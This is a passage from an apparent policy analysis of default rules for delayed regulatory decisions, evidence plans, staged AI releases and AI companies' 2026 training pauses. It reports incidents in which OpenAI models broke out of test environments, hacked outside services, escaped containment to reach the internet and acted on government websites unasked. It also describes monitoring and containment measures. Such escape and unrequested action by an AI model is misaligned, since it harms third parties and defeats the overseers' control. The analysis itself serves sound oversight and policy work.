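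Sweden used this procedure when the Commission missed a December 2013 deadline to set criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. Sweden won in December 2015, and the Commission adopted criteria for one group of products in September 2017. The seed company Pioneer applied in 2001 to grow a genetically modified maize called 1507. In 2013 the court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to move the application forward, but governments deadlocked on it again in 2017 and the Commission still did not decide. EU citizens can also petition the European Parliament, which can pressure the Commission but cannot order it to rule on a product.

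None of these remedies applies to a hold that a private company imposes on itself. Nobody can sue Amazon, for example, for failing to reconsider its moratorium on police use of Rekognition. Outsiders can do little more than press such a company to follow any default it announced in advance.

### Matching the default to the harm

Courts act so slowly that the drafter should assume the default will take effect. The choice between permission and continued prohibition then depends on how large the harm could be and how much of it would happen before anyone could stop it.

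Take the system from the earlier worked example, which brings the public 10 units of benefit a month and has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. Suppose officials miss the review date, then rule correctly three months late. If the hold continues in the meantime, the expected loss is the benefit of a sound system for three months:

0.95 × 3 × 10 = 28.5

If the default is permission, the expected loss is 0.05 × *s* × *L*, where *L* is the full loss the flaw would cause and *s* is the share of that loss that occurs before officials withdraw the system. For a chatbot that a ministry can switch off, *s* might be 10%, but for a model its developer has published for download, it is 100%.

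| Full cost of the flaw (*L*) | Loss from permission if *s* is 10% | Loss from permission if *s* is 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 25,000 | 125 | 1,250 |

Permission is the better default wherever the figure is below 28.5, which includes the small flaw in both columns and the medium flaw only if officials can withdraw the system quickly. With the largest flaw, the hold should continue even if officials can switch the system off. The numbers are invented, but an official who can say roughly which row and column a system belongs in has enough information to choose a default.

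Permission by default, like an automatic expiry date, may make it better for a company to wait than to cooperate. The company may also lobby to keep the regulator's budget small. Officials can reduce this risk by starting the clock only once the application is complete, as the FDA does, and by making the default a limited release. For instance, the health ministry's chatbot could open to a few hundred patients if the ministry misses its deadline, which would keep both *s* and *L* low.

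Continued prohibition has the opposite fault, since the officials who cause the delay lose nothing by it. In the example, a delay of a year instead of three months would raise the loss from holding to 114, more than the 100 units at risk from publishing a model with a flaw of 2,000. Even a sensible hold can therefore become the worse choice if it lasts too long. The best answer is to combine prohibition with a transfer of the decision. The hold stays in place after the missed date, but if officials have still not ruled 30 days later, the decision goes to a named body that must permit or refuse by its own deadline.

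The body that receives an undecided case may know less about it than the officials who failed to decide, and those officials may be glad to pass on a hard question. The drafter can require them to hand over the evidence with a published recommendation, so that they still have to take a position. The receiving body should be small enough not to deadlock and should have no stake in the product. For a decision about a single chatbot, a panel of three experts might do well, while a parliament would be a poor choice.

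A harsher rule suits a different problem, where the regulator has to write something, such as a test or a standard, and needs no one else's consent. Suppose the health ministry has promised to publish a safety test for medical chatbots by June. If it is late, the ministry could have to suspend its own chatbot and refund the developers' fees, while the developers would lose access to the pilot schemes already running in public hospitals. Everyone involved would then want the test finished. But if the ministry still missed the deadline, patients who use those services would be hurt, and officials might publish a bad test to avoid the penalty. A drafter should therefore use such a rule only if the public could tolerate the penalty, and never where one side would secretly welcome it. For example, the threat of a ban on a company's chatbot puts no pressure on the company's rivals, or on an official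 who wanted to refuse it all along.

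## Making the waiting period produce evidence

A panel that takes over an undecided case can only work with the evidence it receives. If nobody studied the open question during the wait, the panel has to guess, as the officials would have had to on the first day. In the worked example with *L* at 2,000, immediate release was worth 140 units and a three-month wait 110, plus 71.6 if testers finished their study. If *q* is the chance that somebody finishes the study on time, waiting is the better choice when:

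110 + 71.6*q* > 140

That requires *q* to be above about 42%. An agency that cannot say who will do the study or pay for it has little reason to think *q* is that high.

### The duty to look for evidence in trade law

Article 5.7 of the *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement)*, a WTO treaty, lets a country restrict a food, plant or animal product before the science is settled, but requires it to keep looking for evidence. A course on trade disputes from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, lists the article's four conditions. The scientific evidence must be insufficient, and the country must base its restriction on the available information. It must also seek the additional information it needs and review the restriction within a reasonable time. A country that stops looking can therefore lose the right to a restriction that was lawful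 when it began.

In 1999, Japan lost a WTO case over a rule meant to keep out the codling moth, an insect pest. The rule made exporters prove that fumigation worked on each variety of fruit separately. The WTO's Appellate Body held that Japan had not sought the information that would show whether the variety made any difference, and had not reviewed the rule within a reasonable time. The treaty had been in force for only about four years, but that was long enough because the missing information was fairly easy to collect. A country may take longer when evidence is harder to get, and it is required only to seek the information, even if it doesn't find it.

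The European countries that lost at the WTO over their national bans on genetically modified crops had also relied on this article. They did not meet its first condition, because the EU's own scientific committees already had enough evidence to assess the risks.

Article 5.7 covers only health risks from food, animals and plants, so it does not bind a ministry that defers a decision on a chatbot. It also doesn't specify who should do the research or pay for it, and a country that neglects the duty faces consequences only if another government complains. The two health systems below went further, with mixed results.

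### Medicare's studies without a timetable

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older and some disabled people, pays for treatment that is "reasonable and necessary". Since 2005 it has also had a middle option, called coverage with evidence development, under which it pays for a promising treatment only for patients who receive it within an approved study. It defers general coverage until there is more evidence.

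*Coverage With Evidence Development* (Zeitler, Gilstrap and colleagues, 2022) identified 27 decisions between 2005 and 2022 in which Medicare made coverage conditional on further study. These had lasted from 1 to 16 years. In four cases, Medicare dropped the study requirement after 4 to 12 years and kept the coverage. In two others, it withdrew the national decision after 10 and 13 years and left coverage decisions to its regional contractors. The other 21 were still open.

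Medicare had not set a timetable for reviewing the results. A company thinking of paying for a study could not tell how long the study would have to run or what would count as success, and it might lose its existing coverage if the result was bad. Zeitler and colleagues wanted Medicare to decide at the start on a schedule, a standard of success, and a plan for dealing with delays.

Four of the 27 treatments had no approved study, so patients could hardly get them, even though Medicare had agreed to pay. Medicare had made one of the four decisions, on antibodies for Alzheimer's disease, only in April 2022, so researchers had not had much time. But it waited ten years for a study of home oxygen for cluster headaches, and in 2021 concluded that none would come. Patients at home were difficult to study, and no company expected to earn much from the answer. A ministry that defers a decision on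 a free, openly published AI model may face the same problem, because no seller has a reason to pay for tests.

Implantable defibrillators, which restart a failing heart, had the opposite history. A few manufacturers wanted access to a large new group of patients, and Medicare had asked specific questions, so a national patient registry was soon running, and it continued for more than 12 years. Hospitals had to enter the data on top of their normal work, so they had a strong reason to leave once Medicare dropped the requirement in 2018.

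In *Research Derived From Medicare's Coverage With Evidence Development Program*, Janda, Moneer and colleagues (2025) counted 116 approved studies of 26 treatments and other items. By July 2023, 32 were complete and 57 had reported some results. Another 14 had ended early, and 16 were of unknown status. Some studies were still young, so these figures understate how many will eventually finish. The studies had also led to 556 research articles, many of which clinical guidelines cite, although Janda and colleagues could not tell how much of this research would have happened anyway. The number of articles also doesn't show how many of Medicare's own questions were answered, which is the useful measure for Medicare.

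CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, revised the rules in August 2024. CMS (2024) promised more predictable evidence requirements, and sponsors of new studies must now submit a schedule of milestones. According to CMS's *Coverage with Evidence Development*, the agency also plans to re-examine the evidence at a date tied to the completion of an approved study or to other available evidence. That should help when a study is under way, but it would have done little for home oxygen, because a study that never starts has no completion date, and CMS still lets companies and researchers decide whether to sponsor one. A Senate bill described in Citeline's *Medicare Coverage With Evidence Development Mandate Expires After Four Years* would have limited each study requirement to four years, but it did not become law.

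The 2024 reform also created a separate route to coverage for new devices. CMS has since stopped taking new candidates while it sets up a replacement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS, FDA announce new program to speed up Medicare coverage*.

Medicare's coverage of a heart valve that doctors insert through a blood vessel suggests that much of the delay comes before anyone opens a review with a deadline. Medicare began covering the procedure within studies in 2012 and revised the terms in 2019. CMS opened a new review in December 2025 at the request of Edwards Lifesciences, the leading manufacturer. Cardiac Interventions Today's *CMS Initiates National Coverage Analysis on TAVR* gave 13 September 2026 as the expected completion date, and CMS announced its decision on 11 September. The study requirement had lasted 14 years, but the review took about nine months.

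Zenopa's *CMS Extends TAVR Medicare Coverage in Win for Edwards* (2026) reports that the decision also set separate rules for patients with and without symptoms. CMS ended the study requirement for patients with symptoms. For patients without symptoms, whom Medicare had not covered before, it now pays for TAVR within studies.

Medical societies responded to the decision by stressing the value of registries, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ACC, STS and SCAI Issue Joint Statement on TAVR National Coverage Determination* (2026). They may be right, but the College helps run the valve registry, and an organisation that collects data may be slow to conclude that it has enough.

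Medicare's method also raises an ethical problem. CMS describes taking part in a study as voluntary, but a patient who declines loses the coverage. People who want an AI system available only in a trial would face a similar choice, though less is at stake with most chatbots than with a heart valve.

### England's three years for a skin cancer tool

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and devices to use. In 2022 it began letting the NHS use some promising technologies for a limited time while their makers collected the missing evidence. NICE has since recast these rulings as "early-use" guidance (Wong and McArthur, *Learning While Using*). Products with more evidence go through a separate process for routine use (Unwin, Njoroge and colleagues, *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies*). Between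 2023 and the writing of its AI plan for 2026/27, NICE published 17 evaluations of AI-based medical devices.

One of the products is DERM, software from the British company Skin Analytics. It examines magnified photographs of moles and other marks and picks out those that may be cancer. Most people whom doctors refer urgently for suspected skin cancer do not have it, so DERM could spare many of them an appointment with a dermatologist. In 2025 NICE allowed the NHS to use DERM for three years under an evidence plan. The open questions included how well it works on black and brown skin, which was rare in the existing studies, and how it compares with a service in which dermatologists look at the photographs themselves.

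The company must confirm that it has arranged the research, report to NICE each year and submit the results at the end. NICE may change or withdraw its guidance if the company does not. The three years end in 2028, when NICE is due to assess whether the NHS should use DERM routinely, so nobody knows yet whether the plan will lead to a firm decision. In the same guidance, NICE kept a rival product, Moleanalyzer pro, out of ordinary NHS use pending more research.

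This is a much tighter arrangement than Medicare's, with stated questions, a responsible company and a fixed period. NICE also helps companies identify the gaps in their evidence. But the arrangement still relies on a company to gather evidence about its own product. Clinics may also find it hard to give up DERM in 2028 if they have come to depend on it and arranged fewer appointments with dermatologists. A ministry that copies the plan should therefore require clinics to keep at least part of the old service running, which would also provide a comparison group.

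### Releasing an AI model to a few people first

AI developers can also collect evidence by giving a model to a limited group first. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that writes text. The company feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam or abuse, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions and promised to discuss its approach again in six months. It released the second version in May, the third in August and the largest in November.

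In the meantime, OpenAI shared larger versions with researchers at four institutions, who studied topics such as bias, extremist propaganda and the credibility of the models' text. Readers in a Cornell University survey rated the largest version's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the next largest, which was already public. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the largest version's text with about 95% accuracy, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

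The survey was useful because it measured how much danger the last step would add. A difference of 0.19 points is a good reason to think it would add little. The absence of visible misuse was weaker evidence, since people may take longer than nine months to find harmful uses. Waiting also became less valuable in August, when two recent computer science graduates published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

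OpenAI's next well-known preview, of Voice Engine, had no such schedule. The tool can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* explains that OpenAI had already used it in products with a few voices recorded by actors. In March 2024, OpenAI previewed the ability to copy any voice. It had planned to give the tool to as many as 100 developers, but cut this to about 10 after hearing from policymakers, educators and others, according to The Japan Times (2024). OpenAI published demonstrations and examples of use, and said that small tests and public discussion would inform its decision on whether and how to release the tool widely. It did not say which results would favour release or when it would decide. More than a year later, only a short list of partners had access, according to BGR.

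Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About 50 organisations received it through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. WaveSpeedAI puts Anthropic's support at $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Anthropic also published a 244-page description of the model, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

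In the worked example, waiting could only reveal a danger. Here it could also reduce the danger, because attackers cannot use a flaw that someone has already repaired. This is a good reason to give defenders a head start, although finding a flaw is only the first step towards repairing it.

Anthropic said from the start that it did not plan to release the Preview to everyone, but that it eventually wanted people to be able to use models of that class safely, according to WaveSpeedAI's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview*. About two months later, it released a model of that class to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that this model, Fable 5, had safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Existing users of the Preview got Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. Glasswing's trusted partners could show how capable the model was,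 but Anthropic needed separate tests to find out whether the safeguards would stop a hostile user.

| | GPT-2 (2019) | Voice Engine (2024) | Claude Mythos Preview (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had access | The public to smaller versions; selected researchers to larger ones | About 10 developers | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more |
| Purpose | To measure credibility, bias, detection and misuse | To inform a decision on wider release | To find and repair flaws in important software |
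| What the company published | Results of its own and partners' research | Demonstrations, examples and safety research | A 244-page description and a count of flaws |
| General release | Full model after nine months | None in the first year | A related model with safeguards after about two months |

### How a preview becomes permanent

A preview can go on without a decision and attract less notice than a complete ban would. The people with the best claim to early access already have it, so they have little reason to press for a wider release. The company can point to its partners' useful work while avoiding blame for what strangers might do with the tool. If it never set an end date, it can call the tool a preview for years.

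Small previews also produce little evidence about misuse. Suppose that *n* developers use a tool and none of them abuses it. By the method used earlier for misuse filters, the highest rate of abuse compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This limit is 26% for 10 developers and 3% for 100. OpenAI lowered the immediate risk by cutting its preview to about 10 developers, but it also gave up most of what a larger preview could have shown. These limits apply only if the developers are a random sample of future users. OpenAI chose its partners, and people it trusted were presumably less likely than strangers to clone a voice for fraud. A longer preview with partners chosen this way could still fail to show how the public would behave.

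The remedy is to enlarge the group in steps written down in advance. OpenAI could have planned to move from 10 developers to 100 after three months, and to 1,000 three months later, unless it found a kind of abuse it had listed beforehand. It could have paid outsiders to attempt fraud at each step instead of waiting for a real criminal to try. It could also have set a date on which it would release the preview more widely, close it, or extend it and give reasons.

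Some tools should probably stay restricted. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that model is available only to vetted security defenders and life scientists, and a permanent restriction may be right for a model that can help with serious attacks. But Anthropic introduced the earlier Mythos 5 with the goal of "opening up more broadly in the future", without giving a date or a test for doing so. If a company has concluded that only vetted people should ever use a model, it should announce that decision and publish the rules for admission. Applicants can then argue about whether they qualify, and everyone else can stop waiting for access.

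### What an evidence plan contains

An evidence plan needs a question, an owner, a budget, an interim report and a stopping point. The example below, with invented figures, is a possible plan for the health ministry's symptom chatbot, which nobody had tested in the country's second language.

| Item | Entry in the ruling |
|---|---|
| Question | In the second language, does the chatbot miss fewer than 5% of descriptions of a heart attack? |
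| Owner | A named university hospital, under a contract with the ministry |
| Budget | $300,000, which the developer pays in advance into an account that the ministry controls |
| Interim report | After four weeks, the hospital publishes how many descriptions it has written and tested, and what is holding it up |
| Stopping point | 300 descriptions, a ninth miss, or ten weeks, whichever comes first |

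The owner must be somebody who will breach a duty if no answer arrives, like the advisory board in the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research. AI companies have moved staff to safety work during pauses, but that does not by itself make any of them responsible for a particular answer. Disclosure laws have a similar gap, because a company that must publish its tests still chooses which ones to run and might skip the one that lawmakers need. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that Anthropic supported such laws in 2025 so that lawmakers could learn about the risks before writing stricter rules. He now wants qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for four specific risks, which would give somebody outside the company a question to answer.

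The developer is usually the best source of money for a study, since it gains most from a release. But it should not be able to stop payment when the results look bad, so the plan puts the money under the ministry's control. If several companies would benefit from one study, as with the sunscreen ingredients, the ministry could charge all of them a fee. If nobody sells the product, the ministry has to pay for the study itself or admit that it is refusing the product.

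In the worked example, the study made waiting worth 41.6 units more than immediate release, so the agency could spend up to that much on the study, or slightly more than four months of the system's benefits. If there is only a 70% chance that the testers will finish on time, the limit falls to about 20. It may therefore be worth paying more for an experienced laboratory that is more likely to finish on time.

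An interim report should show early that a study has stalled. If Medicare had required one after the first year, it would have learned in 2012 that nobody was studying home oxygen for cluster headaches. The report on the chatbot should describe the test's progress but leave out the results so far, because officials who see a few good results may be tempted to stop the test when those results are due to luck.

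Stopping after a ninth miss does not create that problem. The chatbot passes if it misses at most eight of the 300 descriptions, so later answers can't change the result. A chatbot that misses exactly 5% has about a 3% chance of passing, and one that misses 2% has about an 85% chance. If its true miss rate is 15%, the ninth miss comes after about 60 descriptions on average, and the hospital can send the developer its list of failures when four-fifths of the test remains.

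## Pauses by AI companies: what was promised and what was done

The health ministry can hold a developer to an evidence plan because the developer needs its permission. When an AI company pauses its own work, it usually sets the condition, gathers the evidence and decides whether that evidence is good enough. Several companies had promised to stop if a model became too dangerous for their safeguards. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their work, but their published promises explain little about when they stopped and why they started again.

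### Anthropic's promise and how it changed

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic detailed the safeguards for models it expected soon but left those for much more capable models largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later, as Anthropic (2026) recalled when it rewrote the policy. The company had therefore promised to pause for the most dangerous models without specifying what would end the pause.

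Anthropic had the safeguards for the lower levels ready when it needed them. In May 2025 it put its third level into use, mainly against people with modest resources who want to make chemical or biological weapons. It credits the policy with pushing staff to build better filters. But according to its record of policy versions (Anthropic, 2026), it also amended the requirement on 14 May to remove sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to withstand. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and perhaps it was, but because the company made it in the same month it had to meet the requirement, outsiders cannot tell whether it would have met the old one.

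Anthropic had already begun to make its promise depend on what rivals did. In the October 2024 version, it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, reasoning that it would then be adding little to the total risk.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. It also requires Anthropic to publish safety goals and grade its own progress towards them, but Anthropic doesn't treat those goals as hard commitments.

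Appendix A of the policy contains what is left of the promise. If its safeguards were inadequate, Anthropic would delay its work if it were clearly ahead of its rivals and had time to spare, or if all its serious rivals had strong safeguards, since it would then be the one adding the danger. Neither commitment covers a close race in which some rival has weak safeguards, which may well be when a pause matters most. The race does seem close. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote in November that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

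### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

One problem was that nobody could say for certain when a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, Anthropic says, its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. A laboratory trial with real people takes so long that more powerful models are available before it ends. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

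A promise to pause makes that uncertainty worse, because it gives the company a reason not to declare a threshold crossed. Anthropic says it added the safeguards anyway in doubtful cases, which partly answers this worry. But it was able to implement those safeguards, and at higher levels it might face a requirement that it could not meet. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. A company that expected to stop its main business for years after declaring a threshold crossed would be strongly tempted to conclude that it had not been crossed.

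Dropping the pause removes this temptation. Anthropic could have removed much of it without dropping the promise, by letting an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's broader argument was that if careful developers stop, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. A simple calculation shows what this argument needs. Suppose that three companies each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in some period, and that a pause to finish its safeguards would cut a company's chance to 1%. If the chances are independent, the total risk is:

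| What the companies do | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nobody pauses | 14.3% |
| One pauses and its rivals carry on as before | 10.7% |
| One pauses and the risk from each rival rises to 7% | 14.4% |
| All three pause | 3.0% |

A company that pauses alone achieves about a third of the benefit of all three pausing, if its rivals behave as before. The benefit disappears if the risk from each rival rises from 5% to about 6.9%, perhaps because rivals hire the company's researchers or take more risks to win its customers. These numbers are invented, but they show that Anthropic's argument depends on a large reaction from rivals. A pause of several years could plausibly provoke such a reaction, but a six-week pause probably would not.

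Rivals might instead copy a company's promise to pause. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of its own. Rivals might copy the withdrawal of such a promise in the same way.

Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, raised a different objection to version 3.0. He worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The later revisions did not fully address this concern. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, but any company can do that. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an outside review, which may produce a warning, but the reviewers cannot order a pause.

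### What other companies promised

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, updated in December 2025, compares the policies of twelve companies. It treats halting deployment and halting development as separate commitments. This matters because a company can withhold a model from the public while continuing to train it or use it for internal research.

| Company and date of text | What leads to a halt | What would end it |
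|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model reaches the "Critical" level in an area such as hacking | OpenAI has specified safeguards that would be adequate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Available safeguards may not be enough; a hold is one possible response | Google DeepMind can apply adequate safeguards |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Microsoft finds a risk it cannot reduce enough | Methods for reducing the risk catch up |
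| Anthropic, February 2026 | Safeguards are inadequate, and Anthropic is clearly ahead or its rivals are well protected | Safeguards become adequate, or Anthropic loses its lead |

All four companies say in general terms that a halt would end when safeguards are good enough for the danger. In these texts, none of them sets a date for a new decision, gives that decision to anyone outside the company, or says what happens if adequate safeguards never arrive. OpenAI's condition is weaker than it looks, since a company can specify a safeguard long before building it.

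Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take their rivals' conduct into account. In the same 2025 text, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but promised to announce the change publicly. Google DeepMind warned that its measures would be worth much less if other developers did not adopt them. If every company may relax its requirements because another has done so, one careless developer can weaken the promises of all the others.

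### The pauses of 2026

The pauses of 2026 affected different stages of a model's development and use. In pretraining, a model learns from a very large amount of data, mostly text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. Afterwards the company can use the model internally, release it to the public, or both.

| What stopped | Trigger | Announced | Restart condition | Who judges | Restart | Restart disclosed |
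|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | July hacking incident; signs that a coming model was dangerously good at hacking | 18 August | Better security and monitoring | OpenAI | After two weeks | 18 August |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | 18 August | More evidence of alignment | OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear |
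| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model got out of a restricted environment | About 25 September | Confidence in additional safeguards | OpenAI | 1 October | 23 October |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | No incident; a higher safety standard | 30 November | Enough progress on security and alignment | Anthropic | January at the earliest | Pending |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Safeguards behind capabilities | 30 November | Better misuse filters | Anthropic | Pending | Pending |
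| Anthropic: use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | No incident; an experiment | 30 November | 14 days pass | Nobody needs to | After 14 days | Known in advance |

### OpenAI stops in the summer

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then examined each kind of job separately before letting that kind resume, and gave safety research priority in moving to more secure systems. Like the FDA's partial holds on drug trials, this let some useful work continue while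 the rest waited.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It announced this pause on 18 August, after it had ended, so outsiders could not ask beforehand what the restart would depend on. Its largest planned run was still on hold while smaller experiments produced "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI did not say in the announcement how much evidence would be enough or when it would decide.

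OpenAI was more precise about individual alarms. Its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a good default, because work stops while the teams are undecided, and a mistaken pause does little harm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, so it will be under some pressure to economise. The company published no comparable rule for deciding when a whole training programme may restart.

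OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its frontier safety policy, should have helped with that decision. On 7 August, the company determined that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the framework's Critical level for hacking. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development when a model reaches that level, until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the rule did not cover a model that only might have reached it. OpenAI let some of Astra's training and evaluation continue under its strictest security and kept many other jobs paused. That may have been a sensible compromise, and it resembles the way Anthropic handled doubtful cases.

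According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was already rewriting the framework when it made these announcements. It had a fair reason, since the danger had appeared during training and testing, before any release, and OpenAI wanted the new version to connect its safeguards across both stages. Yet Anthropic had also rewritten its policy as its models approached the higher thresholds, and a promise about a future danger gives little assurance if the company replaces it when the danger arrives.

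### OpenAI stops again in September

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had acted on federal government websites in ways nobody had asked for. Hours later it announced a pause in training its latest models, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report. This time the public learned of the pause near its start. OpenAI gave no end date and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

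OpenAI linked this pause to another incident, in which an internal research model briefly got limited internet access from a restricted environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* dates the incident to 20 September, but KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report, dates it to 2 September. Depending on which date is right, OpenAI announced the pause within about five days of the incident or more than three weeks after it, which would be slow.

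On either date, the incident suggests that OpenAI resumed too much of the work in August, before its new controls were ready. The company had written that month that it designed the controls so that one compromised job could not reach the internet by itself, but a model reached it within about five weeks. OpenAI had only started to put some of the controls in place, so the incident does not prove that the finished controls would have failed.

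OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, about six days after it announced the pause. It disclosed this 22 days later, on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Until then, anyone relying on the September announcement could have believed that training was still suspended. The Reuters report refers to frontier training in general, so it does not show whether the large run from August also restarted.

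Before the second restart, OpenAI barred internet access for frontier training and used its strongest models to attack its own containment. These changes were easier to check than the restart condition it had announced, because an outside inspector can establish whether a system is connected to the internet but cannot measure executives' confidence. OpenAI could have announced the ban as its restart condition as soon as it chose that remedy.

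On 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training its frontier models, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. If these outside groups had reported before the restart, OpenAI could have fixed the vulnerabilities first, though the pause would have been longer. The findings do not show that the restart was reckless, because skilled testers find weaknesses in most large systems.

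In OpenAI's defence, it stopped valuable work twice in three months without a court or regulator ordering it to. It described the August measures as costly and admitted that they had delayed its research. It also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Both pauses were short, which fits reasonably well with the worry raised at the start that company pauses would end too soon. They also show that a company under public pressure may stop work sooner than its written policy requires.

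### Anthropic stops before an incident

In September, when Amodei first called for the industry to slow down, Anthropic moved some teams to safety work and set exit criteria for their return. These criteria give a team something definite to finish, but outsiders can use them only if the company publishes both the criteria and the results.

The November delay was larger. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and the protection of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). It had decided that its alignment and security were not yet good enough for those models. Amodei emphasised that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay.

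Anthropic probably had no duty to do any of this under version 3.0 of its policy. Amodei described the race as close, so the company hardly had the clear lead that would have required it to delay. It chose to pause, as version 3.1 explicitly allowed, so the policy contains no rule for when this pause should end.

The decision is also in tension with the argument that careful companies must not stop alone. Amodei would reply that he has slowed down without stopping, and that he still wants rules that bind everyone. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he favours a law "blocking the training or deployment of models" past certain thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Anthropic set itself a similar requirement in 2023.

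Stopping general releases until misuse filters improve protects the public from misuse of new models, but Anthropic can still use those models itself. The company will partly limit that use by waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei presents the wait as an experiment and a small step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

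Of the six pauses in the table, only the 14-day wait has a fixed end. As with the waiting period for American mergers, the company may go ahead when the time is up unless someone stops it. But during a merger's waiting period, agency officials look for problems. Amodei has announced no test that a model must pass within the 14 days. Staff may well find a problem and act on it, but if nobody looks for one, the wait will still end.

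### How much six weeks can achieve

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be almost half of it. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks.

The gap exists mainly because Anthropic delayed one training run while the rest of its research continued. Its staff can still improve their methods and run smaller experiments, then use what they learn when the large run begins. Lifland, who wrote up the estimate, thinks his group's model slightly understates the delay. Even if the true delay were three times the estimate, the world would gain little more than a week.

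But the two to three days measure only how much later dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic's security engineers still get six more weeks to protect the weights before the new model exists. If they finish, the weights will be better defended from the day training starts. So the delay could be worthwhile for protecting this model even if it gives society almost no extra time to adapt. Its value would be easier to judge if Anthropic had named the security measures it expected to complete by January.

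The same estimate weakens the claim that Anthropic gave up a lot. If progress slips by only a few days, the company has lost little of its lead, although it may lose sales if the new model reaches customers six weeks late. Critics can't consistently call the delay trivial for safety but dangerous for Anthropic's position, nor can its defenders claim the reverse.

Lifland expects more from the 14-day wait. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, his group's median estimate is that it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei would like a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would delay these milestones by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. The delays add up because the wait applies to every new model rather than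 to one run. All these figures come from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty, so the comparison between the two measures is probably more reliable than any single number.

### Doubts about the motive

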